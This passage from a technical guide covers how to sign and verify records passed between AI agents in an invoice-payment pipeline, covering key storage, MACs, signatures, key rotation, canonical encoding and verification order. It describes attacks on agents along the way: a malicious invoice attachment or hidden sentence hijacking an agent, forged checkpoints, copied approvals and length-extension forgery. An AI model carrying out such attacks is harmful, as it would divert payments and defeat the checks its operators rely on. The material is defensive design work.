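A company can also keep its keys in a separate signing service. The checker's runtime logs in to the service and sends it the record, and the service returns a signature. AWS recommends doing this with its Key Management Service (KMS), where the sending agent calls "Sign" and the receiving agent calls "Verify".

A valid signature then shows that someone logged in as the checker requested it, or that an administrator of the service misused their access. An attacker who takes over the checker's runtime can still request signatures but cannot copy the key, so the company can stop them by blocking the login. The service can also log each request. AWS suggests alarms for agents that sign when they should only verify, and for sudden increases in signing. If the service has separate permissions for making and checking tags, even a MAC key can identify the writer,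 because the payer can ask the service to check a tag but not to make one.

The service has to use the right key for each caller. AWS advises separate signing keys for each *trust zone*, a group of agents that the company trusts equally, so that one leaked key does not expose the whole system. AWS also says that a signature proves which agent sent a message, but a key shared by a whole zone cannot prove this by itself. If the invoice reader and the checker can both use their zone's key, the payer knows only that a member of the zone signed. The service's log might show which agent made the request, but the payer doesn't read that log before it pays. The company should therefore have at least one key per zone and give each agent that can trigger a payment its own key.

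AWS also recommends automatic key rotation. A team should check whether this covers its signing keys, because KMS has traditionally offered automatic rotation only for symmetric encryption keys, not public-key pairs.

### Encrypted saved state

*Authenticated encryption* scrambles data with a secret key and adds a tag, so that a reader with the key can recover the data and detect any change to it. It suits saved state such as LangGraph's checkpoints, which may contain confidential material. Its tag, like any tag checked before loading, would also have exposed the forged checkpoint in Porat's attack. Encryption without a tag is not enough, because some methods let an attacker alter the scrambled data without the reader noticing.

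But the same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who can read the saved state can also produce it. If all three agents have the key, the encryption has the same weakness as a shared MAC key. AWS lists using a single encryption key for all agents as a mistake for a related reason, because one leak exposes every message.

If the payer's runtime is the only program that saves and loads the payer's checkpoints, a key that only this runtime holds is enough to show who wrote them. Once a second program needs to read them, the company can add a public-key signature made with the payer's own key.

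### Where to keep the keys

All of these arrangements fail if an attacker can read the key. The key should stay in the runtime or a key service and never enter a prompt. A model cannot compute an HMAC reliably, and anything in its input can end up in logs, in memory, or in a reply to a cleverly worded request.

If an agent can run shell commands and its key is in a file that its own account can open, the model can request a command that prints the file, and the key then enters the prompt as a tool result. The runtime should sign each record in the code that writes it, and should not offer the model a tool that signs any text the model supplies. With such a tool, anyone could get a signed approval just by persuading the model to ask for one.

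Agents that run in the same process or under the same account on a machine may in effect share one identity, even if each has its own key. If the invoice reader and the checker run in one Python program, the malicious attachment that takes over the invoice reader can read the checker's private key from memory. Separate accounts, containers or machines prevent this, as long as the keys are separate too. Bob's sessions all run on one trusted machine, where a separate secret for each session mainly guards against a mistaken or dishonest name in a claim. It offers little protection against a session that can open the other sessions' files.

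A signing service doesn't necessarily solve this. Cloud providers often attach a login to a whole machine, and any program on the machine can use it. In that case, the service authenticates only the machine and signs for any agent on it that sends a request.

MemLineage's guarantees depend on the same separation, because its design assumes that an attacker cannot read the private keys or tamper with the program that holds them. The company can test its own pipeline for this separation by asking whether someone in full control of the invoice reader could get a signature from the checker's key by any route. If so, the two agents count as one writer.

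### The writer registry

A signature shows which key made it, and the payer still has to know whose key that is. The *writer registry* is a protected list of the writers, their keys and the records that each may write. For the invoice pipeline, it might look like this:

| Key | Writer | May write | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inv-1` | Invoice reader | `run:*:invoice` | Active |
| `chk-1` | Checker | `run:*:approval` | Retired |
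| `chk-2` | Checker | `run:*:approval` | Active |
| `pay-1` | Payer | `run:*:payment` | Active |

The registry contains only public keys, so it doesn't have to be secret, but whoever can change it decides who counts as the checker. It should not be in the Redis store it protects. The company could distribute it with the payer's code, have a second person review each change, and give the agents read-only access.

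The most dangerous change attaches a new key to an existing name. If someone replaces the checker's public key with their own, the payer will accept their forgeries and reject the checker's real approvals, and the registry will look much the same as before.

*MemLineage* reports that early mistakes with registration and key changes shaped its design. The registry now refuses a second registration under an existing ID, which might otherwise silently overwrite the first, and changing a key requires a separate command. The paper warns that without these rules, a partly trusted host could attach an attacker's key to a registered writer and present old entries as the attacker's work.

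The simplest protection is never to change the key in an existing row. A new key gets a new row and a new identifier, as `chk-2` did, and each signed record includes the identifier of the key used to sign it. The company can also derive the identifier from a hash of the public key, so a reader can detect a swapped key by recomputing the hash.

### Replacing and revoking keys

*Rotation* means replacing a key on schedule, before anything has gone wrong. To rotate the checker's key without interrupting payments, the company does the following:

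1. The checker's runtime or the key service creates a new key pair, and the private key stays where it was made.
2. An administrator adds the new public key to the registry beside the old one.
3. Every reader loads the new registry.
4. The checker starts signing with the new key.
5. When no unpaid approvals signed with the old key remain, the administrator marks the old key as retired. Auditors can still use it to check old records, but the payer no longer acts on it.

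If the company skips step 3, the payer will refuse genuine approvals because it doesn't recognise the key.

*Revocation* withdraws trust from a key that someone may have stolen, and it has to be much stricter. The payer should reject everything signed with a revoked key, including approvals that are probably genuine. Rejecting only the records dated after the theft is not enough, because a thief can put any date in a record before signing it. The checker can review the unpaid invoices again and sign new approvals with its new key. An old record can still serve as evidence only if something the thief cannot alter, such as a separate log, shows that it existed before the theft.

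How much work this takes depends on the arrangement. If one of ten agents loses its private signing key, the company creates one new pair and updates the registry. With pairwise MACs, it has to replace the 18 keys the agent held. With a single shared key, it has to replace the key on all ten agents, and until it finishes, some agents will reject good records or accept forged ones.

### Stolen keys in ASP.NET and SharePoint

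ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, shows how much damage a leaked key can do. Some ASP.NET pages send their saved state to the visitor's browser in a hidden field called ViewState, and the browser returns it with the next request. Since visitors can edit what their browsers send, the server attaches a MAC computed with one of its *machine keys*. When the state comes back, the server checks the MAC and then turns the state back into objects, much as LangGraph does with a checkpoint.

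Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) describes how an attacker who has a website's keys can run code on its server. The attacker puts malicious code in a ViewState, computes a valid MAC with the key and sends the result to the website. The server accepts the MAC and runs the code. In December 2024, an unidentified attacker did this with a key published online and installed Godzilla, a toolkit for controlling hacked servers.

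Microsoft then found more than 3,000 usable machine keys in public places such as code repositories and documentation. Developers had been copying keys like these into their own applications. The figure is for exposed keys, not hacked websites, and Microsoft describes the attacks it saw as limited. It removed some sample keys from its own documentation and published hashes of the known keys so that administrators can check whether they use one. For the invoice pipeline, this means generating every key afresh rather than keeping any that came with an example.

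In July 2025, attackers stole secret machine keys from servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which uses ASP.NET. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), they uploaded a small script, often named `spinstall0.aspx`, that read the keys and returned them in response to a web request. The attacks affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's online service.

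Microsoft had published security updates for all supported versions by 21 July. The updates closed the flaw, but an attacker with a stolen key could still forge ViewState that a patched server would accept as its own. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore calls it critical to rotate the machine keys after updating and then restart the web server software on every SharePoint server. The security firm Eye Security also warned in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) that "patching alone is not enough." Rebooting alone doesn't help either, because the key survives a reboot and Windows does not replace it automatically, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center.

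Official advice on when to rotate keys varies but is compatible. Microsoft advised rotating them after the update, while CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told organisations to do so both before and after. In July 2026, when attackers were stealing SharePoint machine keys through new flaws, CISA (2026) advised organisations to find and remove any key-stealing programs before rotating, because attackers could otherwise take the new keys too. An early rotation locks out attackers who have no other way in, but an organisation still needs a final rotation after it has closed the flaw and removed whatever the attackers left behind.

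The company also has to act fast. The Stack's *You had six days to patch the latest SharePoint flaw* reports that Microsoft released a patch for another SharePoint flaw on 14 July 2026, and that by 20 July the security firm watchTowr was seeing attempts to exploit it, with attackers taking machine keys in a single request.

A valid tag on nonsensical content can indicate a stolen key. In the KnowledgeDeliver case, Sugiyama and colleagues relied on two different messages in the Windows event log. One means that a ViewState failed the integrity check, so an attacker may have tried the wrong key. The other means that it passed the check but was invalid in some other way, which suggests that the sender had the right key. The payer's runtime could log the same distinction. An invalid tag on an approval may only be a bug, but the runtime should send an urgent alert if the tag is valid and the approval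 is for a run that never existed.

Public-key signatures would not have protected the SharePoint servers, because the server that checks the ViewState also writes it and would have held the private key. They help more in the invoice pipeline, where writers and readers are separate. Someone who breaks into the payer gets no key that can sign approvals, but someone who steals the checker's private key can still forge them, as the SharePoint attackers forged ViewState.

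### Which arrangement to choose

For the invoice pipeline, the best default is to give each agent its own Ed25519 key pair and a separate account. If the company already uses a key service, it can keep the private keys there. Pairwise MACs would also protect the payer, but the company would have to add tags for every new reader and could not use the MACs to settle a dispute.

| Arrangement | Who could have produced a record that passes? | Choose it when |
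|---|---|---|
| Store access rules alone | Anyone with write access, administrators, anyone who can restore a backup | A false value would do little harm, or as an addition to signing |
| One MAC key for all agents | Any agent, or anyone who takes over one of them | The agents already count as one writer and only outsiders are a concern |
| A MAC key per writer and reader pair | The writer or that one reader | There are few readers and nobody else needs proof |
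| Signing service with a key per agent | Anyone who can log in as the writer, or who administers the service | The company wants keys that attackers cannot copy and a log of each signature |
| Public-key signature per writer | Anyone who can use the writer's private key | Several agents read the record, or an auditor may need to check it |
| Authenticated encryption of saved state | Anyone with the encryption key | One runtime saves and loads its own confidential state |

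## Building and signing the record

Suppose the checker now has its own key pair and signs only the word `approved`. The payer finds that word with a valid signature and sends the money. This is barely safer than an unsigned flag, because the signature is valid for that word in any run.

### Copying an approval to another run

Run 4811 was an ordinary invoice for €310, and the checker approved it. Run 4812 is the invoice for €18,400 that no purchase order matches. Someone with only the Redis password can make the payer pay it:

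1. They read `run:4811:approval`, which contains `approved` and the checker's signature.
2. They write both, unchanged, under `run:4812:approval`.
3. The payer checks the signature with the checker's public key. The check succeeds, because the checker did sign that word.
4. The payer sends €18,400.

The attacker did not need the signing key. They can copy the same genuine approval for every later run. A MAC tag on the bare word would fail in the same way.

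To prevent this, the checker has to sign the run and the record's name in the store together with its decision. If the payer asks for `run:4812:approval` and gets a record that names `run:4811:approval`, it can refuse the record. The payer has to compare the names itself, because the signature on the copied record is still valid.

### What to include in the record

An approval needs the following fields, all of them under the signature. (Redis calls a record's name its "key", which has nothing to do with cryptographic keys.)

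| Field | Example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Store name | `run:4812:approval` | Copy the record to another name |
| Run | `4812` | Reuse the record for another run |
| Purpose | `payment-approval.v1` | Present something the checker signed for another reason as an approval |
| Writer | `checker` | Return a record to the agent that wrote it, if both directions share a MAC key |
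| Key identifier | `chk-2` | Make readers look up the wrong key |
| Version | `1` | Put back an earlier decision after the checker has changed it |
| Time | `2026-10-07T09:14:05Z` | Pass off a decision from before a payment stop as a later one |
| Expiry | `2026-10-07T10:14:05Z` | Keep an unused approval and present it months later |
| Payload | Decision, supplier, amount, hash of the invoice record | Change what the checker approved |

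The store name here already contains the run number, but the separate field matters in a queue, where the name might be just `payments`, or if the company later changes how it names records. The version, time and expiry are useful only if a reader compares them with something, such as its clock or the last version it accepted.

The signed name prevents copying within the store, but the checker may also sign things elsewhere, such as a daily report to the accounts staff. The purpose field distinguishes those signatures from the ones on stored values. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for signed messages between agents that enforces this separation strictly. The protocol has two kinds of signed object, messages and grants of authority, and the signing program adds a different purpose tag to each just before signing it. The tag is not sent with the object, and a receiver rejects any object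 that already has a field with the tag's name. A sender therefore cannot choose the tag, and a signature on a grant never passes as a signature on a message.

The payload needs the most thought. So far, the payer has taken the amount from `run:4812:invoice`, which the invoice reader signs. An attacker who controls the invoice reader could wait until the checker approves €1,840, then replace the invoice with a validly signed one for €18,400. Both signatures would pass verification. If the approval includes the supplier and the amount, the payer can refuse to pay if they differ from those on the invoice. Including a hash of the exact invoice record also covers everything else the checker saw in it, such as the invoice number.

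PCM messages also identify the *tenant*, one isolated customer or unit within a system, because run identifiers may repeat across tenants. The company would face the same problem if its test system also had a run 4812 and used the same keys, since an approval from the test system would then be valid in the real one. The simplest solution is to use separate keys for testing.

The record doesn't need a field for the signing algorithm. If the writer registry fixes the algorithm for each key, nobody can make readers use a weaker one by editing the record.

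### Turning fields into bytes

The runtime first has to convert the fields into a sequence of bytes, because signing algorithms work on bytes. Simply joining the fields end to end is unsafe.

Suppose the company identifies suppliers by number, and the checker approves €4,200 for supplier `S-17`. The runtime joins `S-17` and `4200` into `S-174200` and signs the result. But supplier `S-1` and the amount `74200` also give `S-174200`, so the same tag or signature is valid for both. Someone who can write to Redis moves the 7 from the supplier number to the amount, and the payer sends €74,200 to supplier `S-1`.

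A separator helps only if it can't appear inside a field. Suppose the record has two free-text fields, a reference and a note, with a vertical bar between them. The reference `A|B` with the note `C` gives `A|B|C`, and so does the reference `A` with the note `B|C`. Writing each field's length before it, instead of using a separator, removes the ambiguity, because the two records become `3:A|B1:C` and `1:A3:B|C`.

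JSON, the text format that most agent frameworks use, marks the boundaries with quotation marks and field names. But the same fields can be written in many ways, since a program may add spaces, change the order of the fields, or write 4.50 as 4.5. If the payer's runtime reads the record and writes it out again before checking the signature, a genuine approval may fail the check.

A *canonical encoding* gives each set of fields exactly one sequence of bytes, and it should never give two different sets the same bytes. *MemLineage* specifies one because an ambiguous encoding would let an attacker produce two different entries with the same signature.

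### Canonical JSON, canonical CBOR or the exact bytes

The best-known rule for JSON is the *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785 by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level, and keeps lists in their original order. It also writes each special character and each number in one fixed way, so `1E30` becomes `1e+30` and `2e-3` becomes `0.002`. It then encodes the text as UTF-8. RFC 8785 is informational, not an official internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it.

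JCS still leaves some traps for a payment system:

- It treats numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above 9007199254740992. A JavaScript program reads a reference number ending in 993 as one ending in 992, so the two would share a signature. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as strings. For amounts, whole cents avoid rounding.
- It does not treat different Unicode spellings of the same character as equal. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and a database that converts one into the other breaks the signature.
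- It sorts field names by their UTF-16 codes, and some libraries sort by UTF-8 instead. The order can differ for names with emoji or rare characters, so field names should use plain ASCII letters.

CBOR is a binary format with much the same structure as JSON. MemLineage signs canonical CBOR and uses one fixed library setting. The setting determines how to write integers and order fields, and it requires every item to include its length at the start. CBOR is compact and stores raw bytes such as hashes directly, but people need a tool to read it. Writers and readers also have to agree on how to order field names, because older and newer editions of the CBOR standard recommend different orders.

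The runtime can avoid canonical encoding by signing the exact bytes it stores. The reader fetches those bytes and checks the signature before parsing them. JSON Web Signature (JWS), a common format for signed data, works this way. It converts the data to base64url, a plain-text encoding of arbitrary bytes, so that other software is unlikely to reformat it.

| What the writer signs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
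|---|---|---|
| Canonical JSON | The record stays readable, and a store may reformat it | The reader has to parse the record before checking the signature |
| Canonical CBOR | Small records with clear data types | The record is unreadable without a tool, and both sides need the same rule |
| The exact stored bytes | The reader can check the signature before parsing anything | Any reformatting breaks the signature |

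Signing the exact bytes is the best choice for the invoice pipeline. Redis returns values unchanged, and the pipeline can check who wrote a record before decoding it. The LangGraph flaws showed that decoding first can be dangerous. Canonical JSON makes more sense if the company stores its records in a database column that rearranges JSON, such as a `jsonb` column in PostgreSQL.

Whichever method the company uses, the runtime should build the record with a JSON or CBOR library, not by pasting text together. Otherwise a supplier could put a quotation mark and a second `amount_cents` field in its company name, and the checker would sign a record with two amounts. Some parsers use the first amount and others use the last. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate field names partly for this reason, and programs that read the record should reject them.

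Parsers can disagree about single values too. Ghosh found that one JSON parser reads the number `1e400` as infinity while another reports an error, and that two common network functions interpret the address `0127.0.0.1` as different machines. PCM therefore rejects anything its verifiers might read in different ways. The company can do the same on a smaller scale by limiting each field to a narrow format, such as whole cents for amounts and a single format for times.

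### How HMAC works

If the company uses public-key signatures, its library turns the record's bytes and the private key into an Ed25519 signature. With MACs, it computes an HMAC over the same bytes:

```
HMAC(K, m) = H((K' xor opad) || H((K' xor ipad) || m))
```

The symbols mean the following:

- `K` is the secret key, and `m` is the message, which here means the bytes of the record.
- `H` is a hash function. SHA-256 processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes and produces 32 bytes.
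- `K'` is the key adjusted to exactly one block. HMAC adds zero bytes to a shorter key. It hashes a longer key first and then adds zeros.
- `ipad` is the byte `36` repeated to fill a block, and `opad` is the byte `5c` repeated in the same way. Both are in hexadecimal, a compact notation for bytes.
- `xor` compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.
- `||` joins two strings.

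With a 32-byte key and SHA-256, the calculation goes like this:

1. Add 32 zero bytes to the key to get the 64-byte `K'`.
2. Combine `K'` with `ipad`. If the first byte of the key is `4a`, it becomes `7c`, and each of the added zeros becomes `36`.
3. Put the record's bytes after this block and hash everything. The 32-byte result is the *inner hash*.
4. Combine `K'` with `opad`. The same first byte now becomes `16`, and the zeros become `5c`.
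5. Put the inner hash after this second block and hash again. The 32-byte result is the tag.

The key should be at least 128 bits long and come from a secure random generator (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*). The simplest choice is 32 random bytes. Because HMAC pads short keys with zeros, a short key and the same key with a zero byte at the end produce identical tags. Pairwise keys that differ only in this way would therefore work as a single key.

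The runtime should use a library's HMAC function instead of its own. A developer can check that it calls the function correctly by comparing its output with published test vectors, such as those for HMAC-SHA-256 in Nystrom's *Identifiers and Test Vectors* (2005), also known as RFC 4231. Checking one vector catches gross mistakes, but Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that proper validation takes many more. The encoder also needs a test, and a developer can compare its output with the exact bytes that RFC 8785 prints for a sample object, which start with `7b 22 6c 69 74` (the text `{"lit`).

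### Why one hash isn't enough

A simpler design would put the key in front of the message and hash both once, as `H(K || m)`. With SHA-256, an attacker can append data to such a message and compute a valid hash for the result without knowing the key.

SHA-256 works through its input block by block and updates a 32-byte internal state after each one. The final hash *is* that state, so anyone who has the hash can continue the calculation. This is a *length-extension attack*. Suppose the checker rejects the invoice, tags the text `run=4812&decision=rejected` in this way, and stores both:

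1. The attacker reads the text and its tag from Redis.
2. They work out the padding that SHA-256 added at the end of its input. It depends only on the total length, so they need to know how long the key is but not what it is. For the length, 32 bytes is a good first guess.
3. They load the tag into SHA-256 as the internal state and continue hashing with `&decision=approved`.
4. The result is a valid tag for the original text, followed by the padding and `&decision=approved`. They store this longer text with the new tag.
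5. The payer's check succeeds. If its parser uses the last value of a repeated field, it reads `approved`.

A strict JSON parser would probably reject the padding in the middle of the record, but the company shouldn't rely on its parser to make up for a weak tag.

The second hash in HMAC prevents length-extension attacks. An attacker would need the inner hash to lengthen the message, but HMAC never reveals it. They could continue hashing from the tag instead, but that would give the hash of a longer outer input. Readers would reject it because they always compute the outer hash over one key block and exactly 32 more bytes.

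### What a valid HMAC rules out

HMAC's security claim is *unforgeability*. An attacker without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid message-tag pair that they haven't already seen, even if they have collected many valid pairs and can choose the new message freely.

The copying attack works because a MAC only stops an attacker from producing valid message-tag pairs they haven't already seen. The attacker has seen the approval from run 4811, so copying it doesn't count as a forgery, and even a perfect MAC can't prevent it. Preventing it requires signed fields and a reader that compares them with what it expected.

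Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 and a good key at 128 bits against forgery, so an attacker would need roughly 2^128 calculations. HMAC's security proof assumes that nobody without the key can distinguish the basic step of SHA-256 from a random function. No one has proved this assumption, but the known attacks that exploit how HMAC chains these steps are far too slow to be practical.

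### The current NIST text

*The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), also known as FIPS 198-1, is the federal HMAC standard from NIST, the US agency that sets such standards. In June 2024, NIST published the text by Sönmez Turan and Brandão as a draft replacement, SP 800-224, and in 2025 it invited comments on withdrawing FIPS 198-1. In April 2026, it still listed FIPS 198-1 as final.

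NIST says it plans to withdraw the old text because the material fits better in a different series of publications and because the text lacks the block sizes for SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. The withdrawal isn't a sign of weakness in HMAC, and the formula stays the same. The draft also adds rules for message authentication that the company can follow now. For example, it doesn't approve the old hash function SHA-1 for this purpose, and it forbids using a message authentication key for anything else.

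### How long the tag should be

Some systems store only the first part of HMAC's 32-byte tag to save space, which makes the tag easier to guess.

A 32-bit tag has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. An attacker without the key cannot tell which one is right, so they have to submit each guess to a reader. If a fast queue worker checks 10,000 entries a second, trying every value takes about 5 days, and a correct guess comes after about 2.5 days on average. The payer checks each run only once every ten seconds, so at one guess per check, forging an approval for one particular run would take about 680 years on average. If the payer is polling 1,000 runs and the attacker would accept an approval for any of them, the average drops to about eight months.

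| Tag length | Average time to guess at 10,000 tries a second |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.5 days |
| 64 bits | 29 million years |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^26 years |

An attacker may guess a valid tag in fewer tries than the average. After 2^*t* different tries at a tag of *λ* bits, the chance of success is 2^(*t* − *λ*). The NIST draft requires tags of at least 32 bits, and a careful risk analysis for tags under 64 bits. It also requires an application with shortened tags to limit failed checks and to stop using the key at that limit. In the draft's example, a system with 64-bit tags accepts a forgery risk of at most 1 in 2^40, which allows 2^24 failed checks, or about 16.8 million.

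An attacker making 10,000 tries a second reaches that limit in 28 minutes and forces the company to replace the key, even without guessing a tag correctly. Shortening the tag from 32 bytes to 8 saves only 24 MB per million records, so the company should keep all 32 bytes. Ed25519 signatures can't be shortened, because a reader needs all 64 bytes to check one.

The reader also has to reject any tag that is not full length. Otherwise, code might compute the correct tag but compare only as many bytes as the record supplies. An attacker could then submit a one-byte tag and need at most 256 tries, or submit an empty tag and succeed at once. The draft requires the tag length to stay the same for as long as a key is in use.

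### Writing a signed approval

In pseudocode, the checker's runtime could store its decision like this:

```
function store_approval(run, invoice, decision):
    if decision is not "approved" and not "rejected":
        stop with an error

    name = "run:" + run + ":approval"
    now  = current_time()

    body = json_bytes({
        name:    name,
        run:     run,
        purpose: "payment-approval.v1",
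        writer:  "checker",
        key:     "chk-2",
        version: next_version(name),
        time:    now,
        expiry:  now + 1 hour,
        payload: {
            decision:     decision,
            supplier:     invoice.supplier,
            amount_cents: invoice.amount_cents,
            invoice_hash: sha256(invoice.stored_bytes)
        }
    })

    signature = sign_with("chk-2", body)
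    redis.set(name, base64url(body) + "." + base64url(signature))
```

The model supplies only the decision, and the runtime fills in everything else. If the model could also set the run or the amount, a sentence hidden in an invoice might cause it to approve a different payment.

The `invoice` must be the copy that the runtime checked and gave to the model. If the runtime fetches the invoice again after the model replies, an attacker may have changed it in the meantime, and the checker would sign an amount that its model never received.

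The last line stores the body and the signature as a single value. If the runtime wrote them under two names, the payer might poll between the two writes, find a new decision with an old signature, and refuse a genuine approval. To use HMAC instead, the company only has to replace `sign_with` with a function that computes a tag for each reader.

### Signed formats for agents

The company would prefer to adopt an existing format, but agent developers haven't settled on one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and finds that the field has made little use of established signing methods. It also lists the integrity of stored memory among the field's weak spots.

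A MemLineage entry contains its own identifier, the content, the writer, a trust level, the write time, a random number that makes the entry unique, and links to the earlier entries that influenced it. It also contains hashes of the original source data and of the prompt at the time of writing, which would help an auditor who has kept the prompt to confirm what the model saw. However, the entry does not record the run, the store name or an expiry. This matters less for notes that an agent finds by searching its memory, but a payer that looks for a particular flag would be open to the copying attack unless the content named the run.

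A PCM message is closer to what the payer needs. It contains the sender, the sender's run and tenant, the recipient, and the requested action with its arguments. A separate signing service adds an identifier, the time and a random number, and signs only if the sender's details match the run requesting the signature. PCM is designed for messages, so it includes a recipient where a stored record would have a store name.

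In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a signed list of requirements that one agent passes to others. Code adds the task's identifier and a random number to the list, writes it as compact JSON with sorted fields, and signs it. The identifier ties the list to one task, so it has the same role as the run number in the approval.

In 48 tasks run with the small model Qwen3-8B, the researchers then had a relay rewrite one requirement on its way to the other agents. When the list of requirements was unsigned, the system committed to a decision that broke a requirement in 79.2% of the tasks. When the list was signed, the system never did this, but it also completed none of the tasks correctly, because it stopped as soon as the signature check failed. Stopping is the right result for a payment, but it also means that anyone who can alter records can stop the pipeline.

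Those runs used HMAC tags. The researchers then replaced the tags with Ed25519 signatures on the same bytes and got identical results when they repeated all 832 checks. All 900 lists in which they changed one byte failed the check, as did all 600 signatures made with another agent's key. A company can therefore design its record first and change the signing method later.

| Format | What it signs | Tied to a run or task? | Tied to a place or recipient? | Time information |
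|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the invoice pipeline | Exact stored bytes | Run | Store name | Time and expiry |
| MemLineage entry | Canonical CBOR | No | No | Write time |
| PCM message | Canonical JSON | Run and tenant | Recipient | Signing time |
| Requirement list | Compact sorted JSON | Task | No | None |

### What A2A signs

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced, is a common way for agents from different companies to communicate. Each agent can publish an *agent card*, which describes the agent and helps others find it. Ghosh reports that version 1.0 lets the card's owner sign it. The signature uses the JWS format over canonical JSON. But according to Chen, Zhu and colleagues, the specification defines no signature fields for messages, message parts, or the *artifacts* that agents produce as results.

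If the checker had a signed A2A card, the payer could confirm that the description of the checker was genuine, but not that the checker sent a particular approval. A2A can run over an authenticated connection, but that protection ends when the receiving runtime writes the message to Redis.

Other agent protocols sign more. ANP, which Ghosh describes, signs each web request with the sender's key and includes a time limit and a check for repeated requests. That signature covers the request in transit, so a runtime that stores only the content loses the signature. The payment protocol AP2 uses signed *mandates* that record who authorised a purchase, under what conditions and until when. These resemble the checker's approval, but they are meant for transactions between a buyer and a seller, not for flags inside one company's pipeline.

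A company that uses A2A can still sign its own records. The checker can send the complete signed approval as data inside an A2A message, and the receiving runtime can store it without changing a byte. The payer then checks it the same way it would if the checker had written it to Redis directly.

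## Verifying a record before acting on it

The payer now finds a signed approval under `run:4812:approval` instead of a bare word. Its runtime can do every necessary check and still pay the wrong amount if it does the checks in the wrong order, or if it checks one copy of the record and acts on another.

### The checks in order

The signed body contains the identifier of the signing key, `chk-2`, but the payer needs that identifier before it can verify the body. The checker's runtime therefore also writes the identifier in front of the body, so the stored value consists of `chk-2`, the body and the signature, separated by dots. Nothing protects this outer copy, but changing it only makes the payer try the wrong key.

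In pseudocode, reading a record looks like this:

```
function read_record(name, run, purpose, action):
    raw = redis.getrange(name, 0, 4096)
    if raw is empty:        return nothing
    if length(raw) > 4096:  refuse("too large")

    key_id, body_text, signature_text = split_into_three(raw, ".")
    body      = strict_base64url(body_text)
    signature = strict_base64url(signature_text)

    entry = registry.find(key_id)
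    if entry is missing or not active:
        refuse("unknown key")
    if not verify(entry.algorithm, entry.public_key, body, signature):
        refuse("bad signature")

    record = strict_json(body)
    if record.name != name or record.run != run or record.purpose != purpose:
        refuse("wrong place")
    if record.key != key_id or record.writer != entry.writer:
        refuse("wrong writer")
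    if not permitted(entry.writer, action):
        refuse("not permitted")
    if not fresh(record):
        refuse("not current")

    return decode_payload(purpose, record.payload)
```

Each step has a reason to be where it is:

1. The payer fetches the record once and limits its size. An approval takes up less than 1 KB, but a Redis value can be as large as 512 MB. Without a limit, anyone who can write to the store could exhaust the payer's memory before it had checked anything. `getrange` returns at most 4,097 bytes here, enough to show that a record is too long.
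2. It splits the value at the dots and decodes two pieces of base64url. This is simple enough to do safely on data from a stranger. The decoder should be strict, because the last character of a 64-byte signature has four spare bits, and a lenient decoder accepts 16 spellings of the same signature. If the payer recognised used approvals by a hash of the stored text, an attacker could respell an old one and present it as new.
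3. It takes the public key and the algorithm from the writer registry. If a record could supply its own key, attackers would supply theirs. If it could choose the algorithm, they could choose HMAC and use the checker's public key as the secret, which some careless libraries would accept.
4. It verifies the signature over the exact bytes of the body.
5. It parses the body and compares the name, run and purpose with what it asked for. This stops the copied approval from run 4811.
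6. It checks whether this writer may cause this action.
7. It checks that the record is current, using the methods in the next section. Checks that remember earlier records belong near the end, because otherwise a worthless record could change what the payer remembers.
8. It decodes the payload and passes the result to the code that pays.

Checking a MAC in step 4 needs more care than checking a public-key signature. An ordinary comparison of two tags stops at the first byte that differs, so a tag with more correct bytes at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure this perfectly would find a 32-byte tag in at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 guesses, which takes about 23 hours at one guess per poll. A *constant-time* comparison checks every byte, so its timing doesn't reveal where the tags differ. Most languages have one, such as `hmac.compare_digest` in Python. Checking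 an Ed25519 signature involves no secret, so its timing doesn't matter.

PCM, Ghosh's protocol for signed messages between agents, also requires a receiver to check the outer format and the signature first, so it does no further work on a forged message. PCM also rejects certain weak public keys that many Ed25519 libraries accept. If one got into the registry, a forged signature could pass verification for any message.

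The time check needs to limit how far in the future a record can be dated, as well as how old it can be. In Leong's test system, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed because the code calculated a negative age, which was below the maximum. Only someone with the signing key could have exploited this, but an expiry should also limit the damage from a stolen key.

### Why decoding comes after verification

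Before step 4, the body could come from anyone with write access to Redis, and any of them could attack a parser that handles it. In the LangGraph flaws, for example, loading a forged checkpoint could run the attacker's command. Parsing the body only after step 4 limits this exposure to anyone who can use a registered key.

The body uses plain JSON, which can describe text, numbers and lists but cannot load a program. A payload may need a richer format, as saved state often does. The runtime decodes the payload only after the permission check has narrowed the possible writers to those allowed to cause that action. To decode an approval, the runtime only confirms that the decision is one of two words, the amount is a whole number of cents, and there are no unexpected fields.

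The function returns the payload it decoded from the verified bytes, and the rest of the program should use only that payload. Leong's test system instead checked each record and then built the model's input from the string it had submitted for checking, not from the content of the accepted record. As Leong acknowledges, the test therefore shows that the check rejects bad records, but not that only authenticated bytes reach the model.

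### A valid signature is not permission

Suppose an attacker controls the invoice reader and writes a record under `run:4812:approval`. The name, run and purpose are correct, the writer field contains `invoice-reader`, the key is `inv-1`, and the signature is genuine. If the payer accepts any valid signature from a registered writer, it sends €18,400.

Only the permission check stops this payment. It needs a table of actions, which the company should protect in the same way as the writer registry:

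| Action | Who acts | Record required | Whose signature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an invoice | Checker | `run:*:invoice` | Invoice reader |
| Pay an invoice | Payer | `run:*:approval` with `approved` | Checker |
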